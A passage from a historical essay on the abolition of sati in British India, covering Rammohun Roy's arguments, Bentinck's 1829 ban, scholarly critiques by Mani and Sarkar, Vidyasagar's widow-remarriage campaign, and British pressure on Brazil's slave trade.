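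Roy answered each charge against women. He argued that men had no right to call women unintelligent when they had never educated them, and that the women who had received instruction disproved the charge. Maitreyi, for example, had mastered the most difficult divine knowledge, which her husband, the sage Yajnavalkya, had taught her. Roy also argued that men who shuddered at the name of death could not accuse widows who offered to burn of lacking resolution. He guessed that men had deceived ten women for every man a woman had betrayed. Some men married ten wives, while a woman who had married only once was expected to die when her husband did or live in self-denial. Roy allowed that women had one fault, trusting too easily, and said it had led some of them to the pyre.

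Roy described an ordinary household to show how much virtue women's lives demanded. The wife cleaned, cooked, carried water, tended the cows and ate whatever the men left. If her husband grew rich, he took mistresses almost in front of her. If she fled his cruelty, he could usually get a magistrate to send her back. High-ranking Brahmans married ten or fifteen women for money and never saw most of them again.

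Lata Mani, a historian of the debate, has criticised Roy for arguing mainly about scripture. The criticism fits much of the two dialogues, which offer a widow lifelong hardship as the better choice, but it fits these last pages poorly because their argument does not depend on which sage had more authority. Roy closed the tract by lamenting that men saw women suffer all this and felt no compassion that might spare them from "being tied down and burnt to death".

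In an 1822 pamphlet on inheritance, Roy gave an economic explanation for the high number of widow burnings in Bengal. The ancient lawgivers had granted a widow a share equal to a son's. Modern commentators in Bengal had reduced this so far that she could claim nothing if she had only one son, or if several sons kept the estate undivided. A woman who had run the household could become dependent on her daughters-in-law when her husband died. Roy thought that many widows burned because they had watched others live this way, and that men married more wives because they did not have to provide for them. He wanted magistrates to license a second marriage only on the grounds allowed by ancient law. So although he advised Bentinck against a law on sati, he was willing to use British officials to limit polygamy, which he considered one of its causes.

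### How far the campaign reached

Roy claimed that his first tract was in "extensive circulation" where sati was most common, and the missionaries agreed that he had circulated it widely, but neither gave a number of copies. From December 1821 he could also publish in the *Sambad Kaumudi*, a Bengali weekly. Its first editor, Bhabanicharan Bandyopadhyay, left over its attacks on sati and in 1822 founded a rival, the *Samachar Chandrika*, which defended the custom. A Bengali weekly of the time probably sold a few hundred copies at most. Readers could pass copies on or read them aloud, but most villagers probably never saw one.

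The fall in reported deaths during the decade of Roy's campaign is weak evidence that he caused it, since British officials were discouraging sati over the same period. In 1828 most of the deaths were still around Calcutta, where reformers were strongest. Sati had long been most common there, so this does not prove that the reformers failed. But about half of the widows who burned were Sudras, and Roy wrote for literate people who cared about Sanskrit law.

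The campaign probably did more to influence people who could change the law. Roy issued his tracts in English because he hoped to change what "some European Gentlemen" thought of the practice, and he dedicated the second to the wife of Lord Hastings, then governor-general. The Friend of India reviewed the first tract within weeks and recommended it to British readers. Because Roy was trying to influence the British, it is hard to credit either without the other.

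The missionaries credited Europeans with starting the debate. They wrote that Indians had begun to examine sati because Europeans kept expressing grief at it, and that nobody could have printed such criticism under earlier Muslim or Hindu rulers. One of them, William Carey, had sent the government three memorials on sati and other religious deaths before 1806, long before Roy wrote on the subject. British opposition therefore came first, but the missionaries could not have argued as Roy did, because few Hindus would have accepted a Christian's ruling on whether Manu outranked Angira.

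### Where the preamble's argument came from

In his private minute, Bentinck agreed with Horace Wilson that it was an evasion to deny sati's place in Hinduism when nearly all Hindus held it sacred. Four weeks later he signed a regulation whose preamble emphasised instead that the Hindu religion nowhere enjoined sati as "an imperative duty", and that under it the preferred life for a widow was one of purity and retirement.

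Both statements can be true, because a rite can be sacred and still be optional, as a pilgrimage is. But the preamble implies that a ban would leave Hinduism intact, and Bentinck had privately accepted that this argument avoided the real difficulty. He evidently thought it useful in public even if it had not convinced him. Its possible sources are Roy, the court pandits and the missionaries.

The missionaries are the least likely source for the preamble. They insisted that no sacred text commanded sati, but they took this from Roy's tract and supported it with Mrityunjay's opinion. Their own argument was that sati was closer to a civil than a religious ceremony, because relatives encouraged it to save the cost of keeping a widow, priests earned up to 200 rupees from it, and it was most common around Calcutta, where Hindus were least strict about religion. The preamble does not use this argument.

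The preamble's two claims, that burning is not compulsory and that a retired life is better, closely match Mrityunjay's opinion. Roy had also published both claims in English, at much greater length. His closest match to the preamble's wording is in an *Abstract* of the arguments, where he asked whether Hinduism "imperatively enjoined" widow burning. But he published the *Abstract* in 1830, after the ban, so he may have been echoing the regulation. The preamble also condemns atrocities that had shocked "the Hindus themselves". This resembles Roy's attack on the ropes, but it could also have come from police reports.

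Roy's orthodox Hindu opponents blamed the doctrine on men who had abandoned their ancestors' religion and "defiled themselves" by eating and drinking with Europeans. They wrote this in their petition of January 1830, which World History Commons reproduces. Since they had no wish to flatter Roy's circle, the petition is good evidence that people in Calcutta associated the argument with it. But blaming apostates also suited the petitioners, who demanded that the government consult only learned pandits. One such pandit, the head pandit of the Supreme Court, had already said much the same as Roy.

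These documents don't show whose text the drafter used. But whether the argument reached him through Roy, a pandit or a missionary, Hindu scholars had worked it out from Hindu texts. This is the internal account's best evidence about the law itself. It shows where the justification came from, but not that Bentinck needed it. Kane also quotes a second justification from the preamble, that the government would respect religious customs only as long as it could do so without violating "the paramount dictates of justice and humanity". Bentinck could have banned sati on that ground even if every Hindu text had commanded it.

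### Eight hundred names against three hundred

About 800 Hindus of Calcutta signed the orthodox petition, dated 14 January 1830. It came six weeks after the regulation but still described the ban as upcoming, which suggests that they had drafted it earlier. They argued that old usage was as sacred as written precept, so it did not matter whether any text commanded sati. They said that widows burned by their own choice, for the good of their husbands' souls and their own. They also claimed that even the Muslim conquerors had never interfered, although Akbar had tried to stop forced burnings. Finally, they pointed out that Acts of Parliament protected their religion and customs.

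In the same month about 300 Hindus, led by Roy, presented Bentinck with an address of thanks. Only about 27 percent of the roughly 1,100 men who signed one of the two lists backed the ban, so the reformers were outnumbered even in Calcutta, where Bentinck thought opinion had changed most. Many accounts nevertheless treat the address as proof that Indians supported the ban.

The organisers of both lists collected names among men they knew, in one city, so neither list measures wider opinion, and no widow's opinion appears in either. Thanking a governor-general could win the government's favour and protesting to him could lose it, so the orthodox figure may understate their support. But a man who publicly approved of the ban could lose his standing in his caste, and 300 men took that risk. Their address came too late to influence Bentinck's decision, but it helped him answer the charge that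 he had attacked all Hindus.

Outside Calcutta there was little organised protest. In *Madhuvidya*, Laddu, Dharmadhikari and colleagues quote Kane's observation that the vast Hindu population did not disturb the peace, or even protest much apart from its petition to the Privy Council. This might mean that most Hindus already agreed with Roy, but it could as easily mean that they revered sati without practising it, or thought resistance useless. Bentinck expected the same calm even though he believed that nearly all Hindus held the rite sacred, so the lack of protest does not show which explanation is right.

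### The appeal to London

When Bentinck refused to withdraw the ban on sati, its opponents founded the Dharma Sabha in January 1830, a society for the defence of Hindu custom, with Bhabanicharan as its secretary. The society raised money and sent an appeal to the Privy Council in London, the highest court for British India. Hindus thus organised to defend sati as well as to campaign against it, and orthodox Hindus used British institutions to challenge the ban.

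Roy sailed for England in November 1830 as envoy of the Mughal emperor at Delhi, who had given him the title of Raja. According to the Utah introduction, the emperor sent him to present the case on sati to the Privy Council, but biographers usually report that the emperor wanted a larger allowance from the Company. Roy used the journey for both purposes. His writings on sati in the collection *Raja Ram Mohun Roy* include a petition to the House of Commons and the address to Bentinck.

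The Privy Council dismissed the appeal in 1832, leaving the ban in place. Roy, who died in Bristol the following year, was in London at the time. His presence there made it harder for the appellants to claim that they spoke for all Hindus, but a panel of British statesmen and judges was unlikely to restore widow burning even without him. The outside power therefore made both the first and the last decision on sati in Bengal.

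In his *Abstract* of 1830, Roy himself named Bentinck and the three members of his council as the government to which "this distinguished merit is due". He also thanked heaven for rescuing women from murder and Indians from the contempt of other nations. In a footnote, he regretted reports that people on both sides had forged sacred texts to strengthen their case.

### The law of 1987

Independent India had to return to the subject of sati in September 1987, when Roop Kanwar, an 18-year-old widow, died on her husband's pyre at Deorala in Rajasthan. Villagers called her death voluntary, but others disputed this. Women's groups in Jaipur protested and obtained a High Court order against a ceremony in her honour, but a huge crowd attended it. Supporters of sati then held their own rallies. Under pressure from the nationwide women's movement, Rajasthan passed a law against sati, and Parliament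 debated a national one in December. The Commission of Sati (Prevention) Act came into force in March 1988.

The Act's preamble repeats almost exactly Bentinck's statement that sati is revolting to human nature and nowhere enjoined as an imperative duty, though it refers to "any of the religions of India" where he had named only Hinduism. Bengali scholars had argued to their British rulers that sati was not a religious duty, and that argument reached Parliament's Act through the British regulation.

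The Act applies whether or not anyone claims that the widow consented. It punishes abetting sati with death or life imprisonment, and glorifying it, as the ceremony at Deorala did, with one to seven years in prison. It also makes attempting sati a crime. Bentinck had set no punishment for the widow, and feminist lawyers objected that the new law could treat a woman pressured by her family as an offender.

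Indian campaigners demanded the Act, against opposition from Indians who revered Roop Kanwar, and an elected Parliament passed it without being made to by any foreign government. This is stronger evidence for self-correction than anything in the events of 1829, but the campaigners' task was different because sati had already been illegal for more than a century and a half. They were enforcing and extending a ban that nobody in power wished to repeal.

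## The case against choosing: how British rule shaped the custom it banned

Bentinck's regulation and India's Act of 1987 both justify a ban on burning widows partly by stating that no religion requires it. Laws against killing do not normally need that support. In *Contentious Traditions*, her 1998 history of the debate, Mani traces this reliance on scripture to British rule. If she is right, neither the external nor the internal account describes what happened. The British had helped to define the Hindu tradition that the first account says they overcame, and Roy, whom the second credits with reforming it from within, was arguing on terms that a foreign government had set.

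### How scripture became the test

In 1772 the Company's government in Bengal decided that its courts would apply Hindu law to Hindus and Muslim law to Muslims in matters such as marriage and inheritance. Few British judges could read Sanskrit, so the courts employed pandits to explain Hindu law. The sociologist Ghazah Abbasi argues in *Empire on Fire* that the plan forced many different local customs into two religious codes and gave new power to the high-caste scholars who interpreted the Hindu code.

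The pandits first ruled on sati in 1805, in response to the case of a twelve-year-old widow at Gaya, in Bihar. Sarkar (2012), in *Something like rights?*, describes the case from official records. Friends of the girl secretly told the local police chief that her relatives were forcing her to burn. He found her stupefied by drink or drugs, and the British magistrate stopped the ceremony and asked the government for instructions. The government asked the Nizamat Adalat whether sati rested on sound religious authority and whether the Company could abolish it. The judges asked their pandits, who ruled that a widow of any of the four main castes could burn if she was willing, unless she was pregnant, menstruating, drugged or below the age of puberty, or had an infant child.

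In Mani's account, officials took rulings like this one for the Hindu tradition itself, although the texts behind them often contradicted one another. Rachel Dwyer, reviewing Mani's book for Times Higher Education, adds that the British gave scripture more authority than custom because they believed Indian social practices derived from scripture.

The rulings were less fixed than officials assumed. The Jugis, a low caste, buried their dead, and some of their widows were buried alive with their husbands. In 1813 a pandit ruled that this broke the scriptural form, which required fire, and that Jugis ranked too low to be entitled to the rite. Four years later the pandits of the chief civil court waived both objections, reasoning that a widow's wish to die with her husband showed exemplary chastity. Sarkar found similar hesitation over the Chandalas, another low caste, whose widows eventually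 received permission to burn.

Once the government treated scripture as decisive, anyone who hoped to influence policy had to cite scripture. Roy, his orthodox opponents and the missionaries all did so. Mani argues that they were fighting over what Hindu tradition was and how far a colonial state could interfere with it, and that the women who burned were marginal to the debate.

The records do contain some of what widows said at the pyre. According to Mani, they talked about the material hardship of widowhood and what society expected of widows, while the men debating their deaths discussed texts. The widows' accounts fit the poverty that Yang found in the returns. Roy wrote about women's hardships as well as scripture, but he too was a man describing women's lives to other men.

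### Who speaks for the widow

Gayatri Chakravorty Spivak, a literary theorist, made a related argument in her 1988 essay "Can the Subaltern Speak?". By "subaltern" she meant a person so far from power that others always speak for her. Spivak summed up the British account of the ban as "white men saving brown women from brown men". Indians who honoured sati said the women had wanted to die. Both sides claimed to know what was good for the widow or what she wished, but neither account came from her. In the title of his 2006 review of Mani's book, *The Question is Not, 'Can the Subaltern speak?'*, Laxman Satya goes on to ask whether she can be heard.

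In 1822, one widow's words did reach the Nizamat Adalat. Houmulia, a girl of about fourteen from the Gorakhpur area, had supposedly pledged to burn, though the police could not confirm it. She jumped from the fire, and her uncle threw her back. She escaped again, ran to a watercourse and told him she would leave her family and live by begging. He swore to take her home, wrapped her in a sheet and put her back in the flames. When she struggled out again, a Muslim bystander struck her with a sword at the crowd's urging.

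The trial judge treated this as murder. C. Smith, a judge of the higher court, thought the uncle deserved pity because the girl had taken a pledge that left him no choice. The court settled on culpable homicide and sentenced the uncle to one month in prison and the swordsman to five years' hard labour. Houmulia had plainly refused to die, but the judges gave more weight to a pledge they had only presumed she made. Smith opposed sati and had urged the governor-general in 1821 to abolish it entirely. Sarkar suspects that he was reasoning as English judges did about labour contracts, which bound workers who had freely agreed to them until the job was done.

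Sarkar draws a more hopeful conclusion from these records than Mani does. Because the rules required consent, officials had to ask a widow in front of the crowd whether she wanted to die, and so had to treat her answer as separate from her family's. In 1817 Mrityunjay, the court pandit, ruled that a widow could withdraw her pledge, and some judges accepted this, though Smith did not. Sarkar argues that over the century a widow's consent to dying turned into something like a right to live, which neither the government nor the pandits had intended.

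She also complains that readings like Mani's and Spivak's leave out the burning and move attention from violence on the pyre to the violence of Western ideas. This is too harsh on Mani, since Dwyer and Satya both credit her with writing about the widows' physical suffering.

Widows' voices were no easier to hear after the British left. According to *Policing Sati*, a study of sati in independent India, the colonial response treated the women as either "helpless and pathetic" or "brave and valiant". After independence, police mostly recorded them as insane but still held them chiefly responsible for their deaths. Mani's criticism therefore applies to men in authority more generally, and colonial rule only partly explains why widows went unheard.

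### The rules of 1813

The government did little with the pandits' ruling for seven years. Between 1812 and 1817 it sent circulars to magistrates and police, and the 1813 instructions established the distinction between legal and illegal sati. A burning was legal if the widow acted voluntarily. By Abbasi's account, the circulars prohibited it if she was under sixteen, pregnant, intoxicated or coerced, or had young children.

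World History Commons says the Company "legalized" voluntary sati in 1813. The word is misleading, because until 1805 the Company had allowed sati without conditions. With the new rules, the Company's government took permission away from some families, but it also told everyone else that it considered their ceremony lawful.

The rules were weak even as restrictions. They were instructions to officials and did not have the force of law. Cornwallis had set up one police station for every 400 square miles, so most burnings probably escaped notice. Between 1815 and 1820, 62 child widows burned in Bengal, the youngest four years old.

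A dispute in Burdwan shows how the rules could both save and endanger women. In 1813 the district magistrate arrested ten relatives of a widow who had burned, leaving a child of two and a half. The Nizamat Adalat told him to forbid his police from using a widow's infant children as grounds to stop a burning. He protested that 114 widows had burned in his jurisdiction in 1811 and 1812, all leaving infants, and that he had since used the rule about infants to dissuade five others. The court asked its pandits when infancy ended, and they settled on three. The magistrate thus kept some protection for mothers of children under three, but a widow whose child had just turned three could now lawfully be burned.

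Bentinck believed that rules of this kind had backfired. In the text published as *Bentinck's Minute on Sati*, he reported a very general opinion that interference had done more harm than good "by lending a sort of sanction to the ceremony". He added that it had hampered magistrates who were trying to prevent burnings, as had happened in Burdwan. This is a striking admission from the head of the government that had issued the rules, but it also helped his case against half measures, and he gave no figures to support it.

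### From 378 deaths to 839

The yearly returns offer a possible test of his claim. The police reported 378 deaths in the Bengal Presidency in 1815, 442 in 1816, 707 in 1817 and 839 in 1818. Abbasi attributes the rise to the government's approval of the rite and writes that the number nearly tripled. It grew by a factor of 2.2, still a very large increase in three years.

Official sanction could have encouraged sati in two ways. Families who had hesitated might have felt safer or prouder when a policeman attended and let the ceremony go ahead, and officials who had been discouraging sati on their own initiative might have stopped. But the returns began two years after the rules of 1813, so nobody can compare numbers for the whole presidency before and after the rules.

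Local figures from earlier years suggest that sati was already common. If the Burdwan magistrate's 114 deaths cover two full years, his district had about 57 a year, compared with Yang's average of 66 for 1815 to 1821. In 1804 Lord Wellesley, then governor-general, ordered a count along a fairly short stretch of the Ganges, which found 116 deaths between April and October. The rules also stayed in place after 1818, but reported deaths fell to 650 in 1819 and then gradually declined further. If sanction caused the rise, something else must have been strong enough to reverse it.

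Cholera explains the timing better. A severe epidemic broke out in Bengal in 1817, and the sharpest increases in sati came that year and the next. More husbands died and left more widows, which is how Bentinck explained a later rise. But to account for all of the earlier increase, cholera would have had to more than double the death rate among married Hindu men wherever sati was common. That might have happened in the worst-hit places around Calcutta, but it is unlikely across the whole presidency. The epidemic also cannot explain the 64 additional sati deaths in 1816, the year before it began.

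Better reporting probably accounts for some of the rest. The first return was a new task for a thinly spread police force, and officers would have recorded more cases once they knew their superiors wanted the numbers. This would also explain why the count never fell back to 378, even in 1828, when officials were openly discouraging the rite. Better reporting cannot explain the drop of 189 in 1819, which looks much more like the end of an epidemic. Cholera and better reporting together could have produced most of the pattern. Official encouragement may have added to it, but the figures do not show that it did.

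In *Spiritual arithmetic*, a thesis on religion and social statistics, Beckett (2019) calls the alarm about widow burning between about 1750 and 1830 an "information panic". The forms used to record satis reflected official concerns. According to Yang, they had a remarks column, which officials used until 1821 mainly to note departures from a legal sati. The government then began asking about the husband's wealth, but districts did not answer regularly until 1824.

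The recorded ages are also uncertain. Bengal did not register births, so the police relied on families, who might not remember when a girl was born and had a reason to overstate a young widow's age. All 51 widows recorded in Hughli in 1815 were supposedly between 50 and 80. Yang's finding that most of the women were elderly probably still holds, but the count of girls may be too low.

The returns limit how much British encouragement could have mattered after 1815. If the count had stayed at its 1815 level of 378 for all fourteen years, about 5,300 women would have died instead of 8,134. Even if official approval caused the entire difference, which is very unlikely, it would explain only about a third of the deaths. The rules may already have raised the 1815 figure, but the earlier counts from Burdwan and the Ganges make it implausible that the rules created the custom.

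They also cannot explain why numbers differed so much between neighbouring districts under the same rules. *Can Religious Norms Undermine Effective Property Rights* (2017) links higher numbers to local laws that let widows inherit family property and to a larger share of Brahmans in the population. Yang's evidence that many husbands were poor still counts against the inheritance motive.

### Who counts as an insider

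Bentinck wrote in his minute that he was the first to depart from the example of "all the Mussulman conquerors", the Muslim rulers who came before the British. The orthodox petitioners of 1830 agreed that these rulers had never interfered. This was wrong, but it suited both sides because it made the ban look like a complete break with the past.

The emperor Akbar thought it strange that men should "seek their deliverance through the self-sacrifice of their wives", a remark that Edward Thompson placed at the front of *Suttee*. François Bernier, a French physician who lived in Mughal India in the 1660s, wrote that the Mughals restrained the practice indirectly. A widow needed the provincial governor's permission to burn, and he gave it only after trying to dissuade her, and sometimes after having the women of his household try too. The Company's approach between 1813 and 1829 was less new than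 its admirers and critics suppose.

Whether this restraint was internal depends on whether the Mughals had been in India long enough to count as insiders. They were Muslims of Central Asian descent, but they lived in India, married into Hindu royal families and had no other country to govern from. If so, Indian rulers were restricting sati long before the British arrived. If not, a powerful foreign dynasty had disapproved of the custom for generations without ending it, which weakens the external account.

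Other opposition was more clearly local. Thompson noted that sati was forbidden in Malabar, on the south-west coast, and thought the reason might be that families there traced descent through women. He also quoted an authority who held that the Tantras, a class of later Hindu texts, prohibited it. The last Peshwa may have refused to allow it in his own territory. Among the Sikhs, Guru Amar Das criticised the custom in the sixteenth century, but Sikh teaching evidently did not determine what a Sikh court would do, since four wives and seven slave women burned at the funeral of Ranjit Singh, the Sikh ruler of Punjab, in 1839.

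Radhakanta Deb, who led the Calcutta campaign against abolishing sati, was in many ways a modern reformer, not simply a defender of tradition. He belonged to the Kayasthas, a well-educated caste whom an influential lawgiver had classed as Sudras. Sarkar argues that defending sati helped men like him claim a higher rank. She also argues that among the Jugis and Chandalas, a widow's death by sati could raise the standing of her whole caste. Both groups later asked for a higher classification in the British census.

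Few low-caste people, and even fewer women of any caste, left a record of what they thought about sati. Traces of them occasionally survive in official letters. The friends at Gaya were local people opposing a particular burning thirteen years before Roy published his first tract, and they saved the girl by informing a foreign government's police.

### Were the British sincere?

According to the historian Andrea Major, Mani thinks the Company banned sati after reassessing its power in practical terms, rather than on humanitarian grounds. In *Sati and the Civilising Mission*, Major accepts that the debate was partly about control, but thinks dismissing humanitarian feeling is almost as misleading as taking it at face value. In her view, political and moral motives were always entwined, as they were in Bentinck's minute.

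The mixed feelings Major found among Europeans had once included open admiration. Seventeenth-century travellers were as likely to praise a widow's courage and devotion as to condemn the rite. In the eighteenth century John Zephaniah Holwell, a Company official, urged his readers to judge it "without prejudice" and described the women's principles as heroic, rational and pious. Major's view that condemnation had become almost universal by the early nineteenth century may be slightly too strong. Sarkar quotes a January 1827 report in the *Calcutta Government Gazette*, published less than three years before the ban, that admired a widow for burning "with a swelling heart and a smiling countenance".

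In her earlier thesis, Major criticises Mani for concentrating on official papers and treating influence as running only from Britain to India. The British were also disputing the limits of religious toleration at home while Bentinck was considering them in Bengal. Parliament removed legal restrictions on Protestant Dissenters in 1828 and on Catholics in April 1829. In 1822 a correspondent of the *Asiatic Journal* called widow burning detestable but insisted that, as a religious act, it was outside British criminal law. The Baptist missionaries, themselves Dissenters, wanted sati to end but still defended the Company's promise of religious freedom. For people like these, the argument over toleration was more than a pretext for extending colonial power.

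### What Mani's argument explains

Mani's evidence is strongest on why people argued about sati as they did. It shows that, starting at Gaya in 1805, British officials asked pandits for scriptural rulings and based policy on the answers. This practice does not explain why the ban came in 1829, because officials had by then been consulting pandits for more than twenty years under several governors-general who left sati legal. Evidence that men ignored widows during the debate also does not show whether the law later saved widows' lives.

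Her argument does help explain the delay. A British law of 1797 promised not to treat as crimes any acts done within families under caste rules, even where English law would. In 1829 the chief justice in Calcutta warned that abolishing sati would break that pledge. Customs that the Company considered unscriptural had no such protection. In 1802 Wellesley outlawed the sacrifice of children at Sagar Island, near the mouth of the Ganges, where some parents threw them into the water to fulfil vows. According to a parliamentary report of 1812, the government had acted against barbarous practices that Hindu scripture did not sanction, but it would not interfere further with sati.

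The comparison is imperfect because sati had far more defenders than child sacrifice did. Still, the same government banned child sacrifice 27 years before sati, and its officials gave scripture as the reason for treating them differently. Sarkar thinks Roy's most effective move was to show that widow burning in Bengal, with its ropes and bamboos, was mere custom and not the rite the texts described. If so, Roy did help bring about the ban, by removing an obstacle the Company had largely created.

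## Was foreign force necessary? Jaipur, widow remarriage and the Brazilian slave trade

The Company already ran the courts, paid the pandits and commanded the police when it banned sati in Bengal, so it is hard to tell how much its power to punish mattered. British power worked differently in three other reforms of the period. In the Rajput state of Jaipur, British officials could advise and press but could not legislate. Hindu reformers in Calcutta asked the colonial government only to permit widows to remarry. Brazil was an independent country with no organised movement against the slave trade, and the British navy seized ships in its harbours.

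### Sati in the princely states

Bentinck's regulation did not apply in the princely states, which made up about a third of India. According to the Center for History and New Media's *Object, Sati Handprints*, rulers such as the maharajas of Jodhpur had given the Company control of their defence and foreign relations but still governed their states' internal affairs, so each prince had to decide whether to forbid sati.

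Andrea Major's book on these states begins where most histories of sati stop, with the ban in British India. *Sovereignty and Social Reform in India*, a review of the book in Reviews in History, describes how Company officials first assumed that the princes would follow the British example after a little tactful encouragement, but most did not. The officials were reluctant to insist because they admired the Rajputs as warriors and expected the nobles to fight for their customs, whereas they, like Bentinck, had thought Bengalis too timid to resist. The Company did not adopt a clear policy of pushing the princes towards abolition until 1845.

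Jaipur banned sati the following year. Its maharaja, Ram Singh, was still a boy, and a council governed for him under the supervision of the British political agent, John Ludlow. The usual story of the ban comes from Ludlow's Victorian admirers, who wrote that he avoided public demands and worked privately on influential men, including a leading financier and the state's chief priest. Ludlow argued that the oldest Hindu authorities did not require a widow to burn, and the priest agreed to declare that living chastely was more meritorious. The council then made sati a crime. By the same account, eleven of the eighteen Rajput states had banned it by Christmas 1846.

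The argument that won over the priest was essentially the one Mrityunjay and Roy had made in Calcutta almost thirty years before. Hindu scholars had used it in Bengal to influence a British government, and a British official now used it to influence the Hindu government of Jaipur.

Ludlow's success does not show that persuasion could replace force, because Jaipur's council was under British pressure even without an explicit threat. Britain passed no law for Jaipur, and the ban carried the authority of Jaipur's own government, but Ludlow was supervising the council he was trying to persuade. The Company had also just defeated the Sikh kingdom of Punjab, the last Indian power able to fight it on equal terms, as every prince in Rajputana knew.

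It is also hard to say why the other states followed. Jaipur was one of the leading Rajput courts, so its ban may have made it easier for lesser princes to act without seeming to betray their caste. But the Company had begun pressing all of them the year before, after fifteen years of mild encouragement had achieved little. The Center for History and New Media describes the pressure on the princes as frequent and informal, which fits either explanation.

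The princes did more than obey orders. Reviews in History stresses that they took an active part in arguments over how India should be governed, and that Rajput ideas about sati changed British ones. Officials who had treated the Bengali widow as a victim came to describe the Rajput widow as a heroine who chose her death. Major quotes the Company's acknowledgement that extending the ban depended heavily on local circumstances and political convenience. The Company would not have needed thirty years to extend it if the princes had been powerless.

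By 1860 all the princely states had forbidden sati, but some families largely ignored the bans. In Jodhpur's ruling house, widows and concubines continued to burn until the middle of the century, and their handprints survive as memorials. In 1861 a slave girl reportedly burned at the funeral of the Maharana of Mewar after all his wives had refused. Deorala, where Roop Kanwar died in 1987, is in the former Jaipur state.

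### Vidyasagar's argument for remarriage

The Indian scholar Ishwar Chandra Vidyasagar began the campaign for widow remarriage. He was principal of the Sanskrit College in Calcutta, a government institution, and one of the most respected Sanskritists in Bengal. In January 1855 he published a Bengali tract arguing that Hindu scripture allowed widows to marry again. The tract reportedly sold its first 2,000 copies within a week, and he answered his critics in a much longer sequel that October.

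Many Hindu widows did not need his help, because lower castes commonly let them remarry. High castes did not, and they married their daughters very young. A girl whose husband died before she had lived with him could spend the rest of her life as a widow. The Company's courts took high-caste scripture for the law of all Hindus, so if a widow did remarry, they could treat the marriage as void and her children as illegitimate.

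Roy had made Vidyasagar's task harder by ranking Manu above every other lawgiver, because Manu wanted a widow to stay single until she died. Vidyasagar needed an authority that could override Manu, and he found it in the Hindu doctrine that the world passes through four ages, each worse than the last and each with its own lawgiver. Under this doctrine, Manu's code suited the first age, when people were strong enough to live by it, while the code of the sage Parashara governs the present age, the Kali Yuga.

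Parashara allows a woman to take another husband if hers has disappeared, died, become a monk, proved impotent or lost his caste. He says a widow may remarry, live a life of self-denial or burn with her husband. Vidyasagar argued that most widows were left with remarriage, because the government had abolished burning and few women in a degenerate age could manage lifelong self-denial.

His opponents replied that Parashara's verse concerned girls who were only betrothed. They also cited later texts called Puranas that list a woman's second marriage among the customs forbidden in the Kali Yuga. Vidyasagar answered that when a law code and a Purana conflict, the law code prevails. His case was neater than Roy's in one respect, because Parashara mentions remarriage outright, whereas Manu never mentions sati. But it depended on persuading Hindus to give Parashara precedence over Manu, their most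 famous lawgiver.

### Petitions and the Act of 1856

In October 1855, Vidyasagar sent the government a petition for a widow remarriage law, with 987 signatures. Radhakanta Deb, who had led Calcutta's defence of sati a generation earlier, organised a counter-petition with 36,763. More petitions came from other parts of India. By the time the legislature voted, roughly 5,000 people had signed in favour of the bill and between 50,000 and 60,000 against it.

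The reformers were thus outnumbered by at least ten to one, much worse than in 1830, when more than a quarter of those who signed either list had supported Bentinck. Signatures are a poor measure of opinion here, because Deb had a network of landlords and pandits to collect them and hardly any of the signatories were widows. Still, the margin was too large for any elected body in Bengal to have ignored. The Legislative Council was able to ignore it because all its members were British, and it passed the Hindu Widows' Remarriage Act in July 1856.

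John Peter Grant, the member who introduced the bill, told his colleagues that he would vote for it to save one little girl from a widow's life, and that he would pass it for the sake of the English name even if nobody ever used it. The Act made a widow's second marriage valid and her children legitimate, but it compelled nobody, and families could still shun a widow who remarried. People could be imprisoned under it only for helping to remarry a young widow without her family's consent, if she had never lived with her husband.

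The first wedding under the Act took place in Calcutta that December, between a pandit and a girl of about ten. Vidyasagar arranged and often paid for the marriages that followed, and went deep into debt. According to accounts of his life, there had been about sixty by 1867, at a cost of some 82,000 rupees. Other reformers arranged a few more in western and southern India. By comparison, Yang estimated that 250,000 Hindu women were widowed in the Bengal Presidency in a single year of the 1820s. Many of them belonged to castes that already allowed remarriage, but sixty weddings in a decade had almost no effect on the high castes whom Vidyasagar wanted to change.

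The Act even made some widows worse off. A widow who remarried lost whatever she had inherited from her first husband, as though she had died. The Legislative Council had meant to give high-caste women more freedom, yet the high courts at Calcutta, Bombay and Madras later applied the forfeiture to women whose castes had always let them remarry. Some of those women could previously have kept the property. The high court at Allahabad refused to read the Act this way.

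Vidyasagar's other campaign, for a law against polygamy among high-ranking Brahmans, is the better evidence that he needed the colonial government. Roy had blamed this practice for some widow burnings. Vidyasagar used the same mixture of scripture and petitions and had wide support among educated Bengalis. But the revolt of 1857 made the British far more cautious about Hindu marriage, and he died in 1891 without seeing such a law. Under colonial rule, an Indian reformer could start a campaign and win the argument, but he could change the law only when the British were willing.

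### Brazil's unenforced law

Brazil was the largest market for slaves in the world when it declared independence from Portugal in 1822. The new emperor, Pedro I, wanted other governments to recognise his country, and George Canning, the British foreign secretary, saw that this put Brazil "at our mercy". According to the historian Leslie Bethell's *Britain and Brazil (1808–1914)*, Canning made recognition conditional on abolition of the slave trade. In a treaty signed in November 1826, Brazil agreed to make importing slaves illegal three years after ratification, in March 1830. It also allowed the British navy to search its ships. Robert Gordon, who negotiated the treaty for Britain, admitted that it went against "the views and wishes of the whole Empire".

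Brazil's parliament passed its own ban on slave imports on 7 November 1831. Brazilians called it a law *para inglês ver*, "for the English to see". Customs officers, police and judges made some effort at first to free illegally imported Africans, but gave up after a few years as coffee planters bought more slaves. British warships caught some slavers at sea and took them before joint Anglo-Brazilian courts. Traders still landed more than 750,000 people between 1831 and 1850, by Bethell's count. Graden estimates 718,000 in *Slave resistance and the abolition of the trans-Atlantic slave trade to Brazil*.

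Britain increased the pressure in 1845 with the Slave Trade (Brazil) Act, usually called the Aberdeen Act after the foreign secretary, which declared the Brazilian slave trade piracy. It let British admiralty courts condemn Brazilian slave ships without a Brazilian judge. Brazil protested that Britain had misread the treaty of 1826, and Bethell thinks the Act may have been illegal.

It did not reduce the trade. The estimates below come from a return to the British Parliament, except the figure for 1852, which is Bethell's. The Times printed the return in a leading article, *Decline of the African Slave Trade*, which a New Zealand newspaper reprinted in March 1853.

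| Year | Africans landed in Brazil |
|---|---|
| 1842 | about 17,400 |
| 1843 | 19,095 |
| 1844 | 22,849 |
| 1845 | 19,453 |
| 1846 | 50,324 |
| 1847 | 56,172 |
| 1848 | 60,000 |
| 1849 | 54,000 |
| 1850 | 23,000 |
| 1851 | 3,287 |
| 1852 | fewer than 1,000 |

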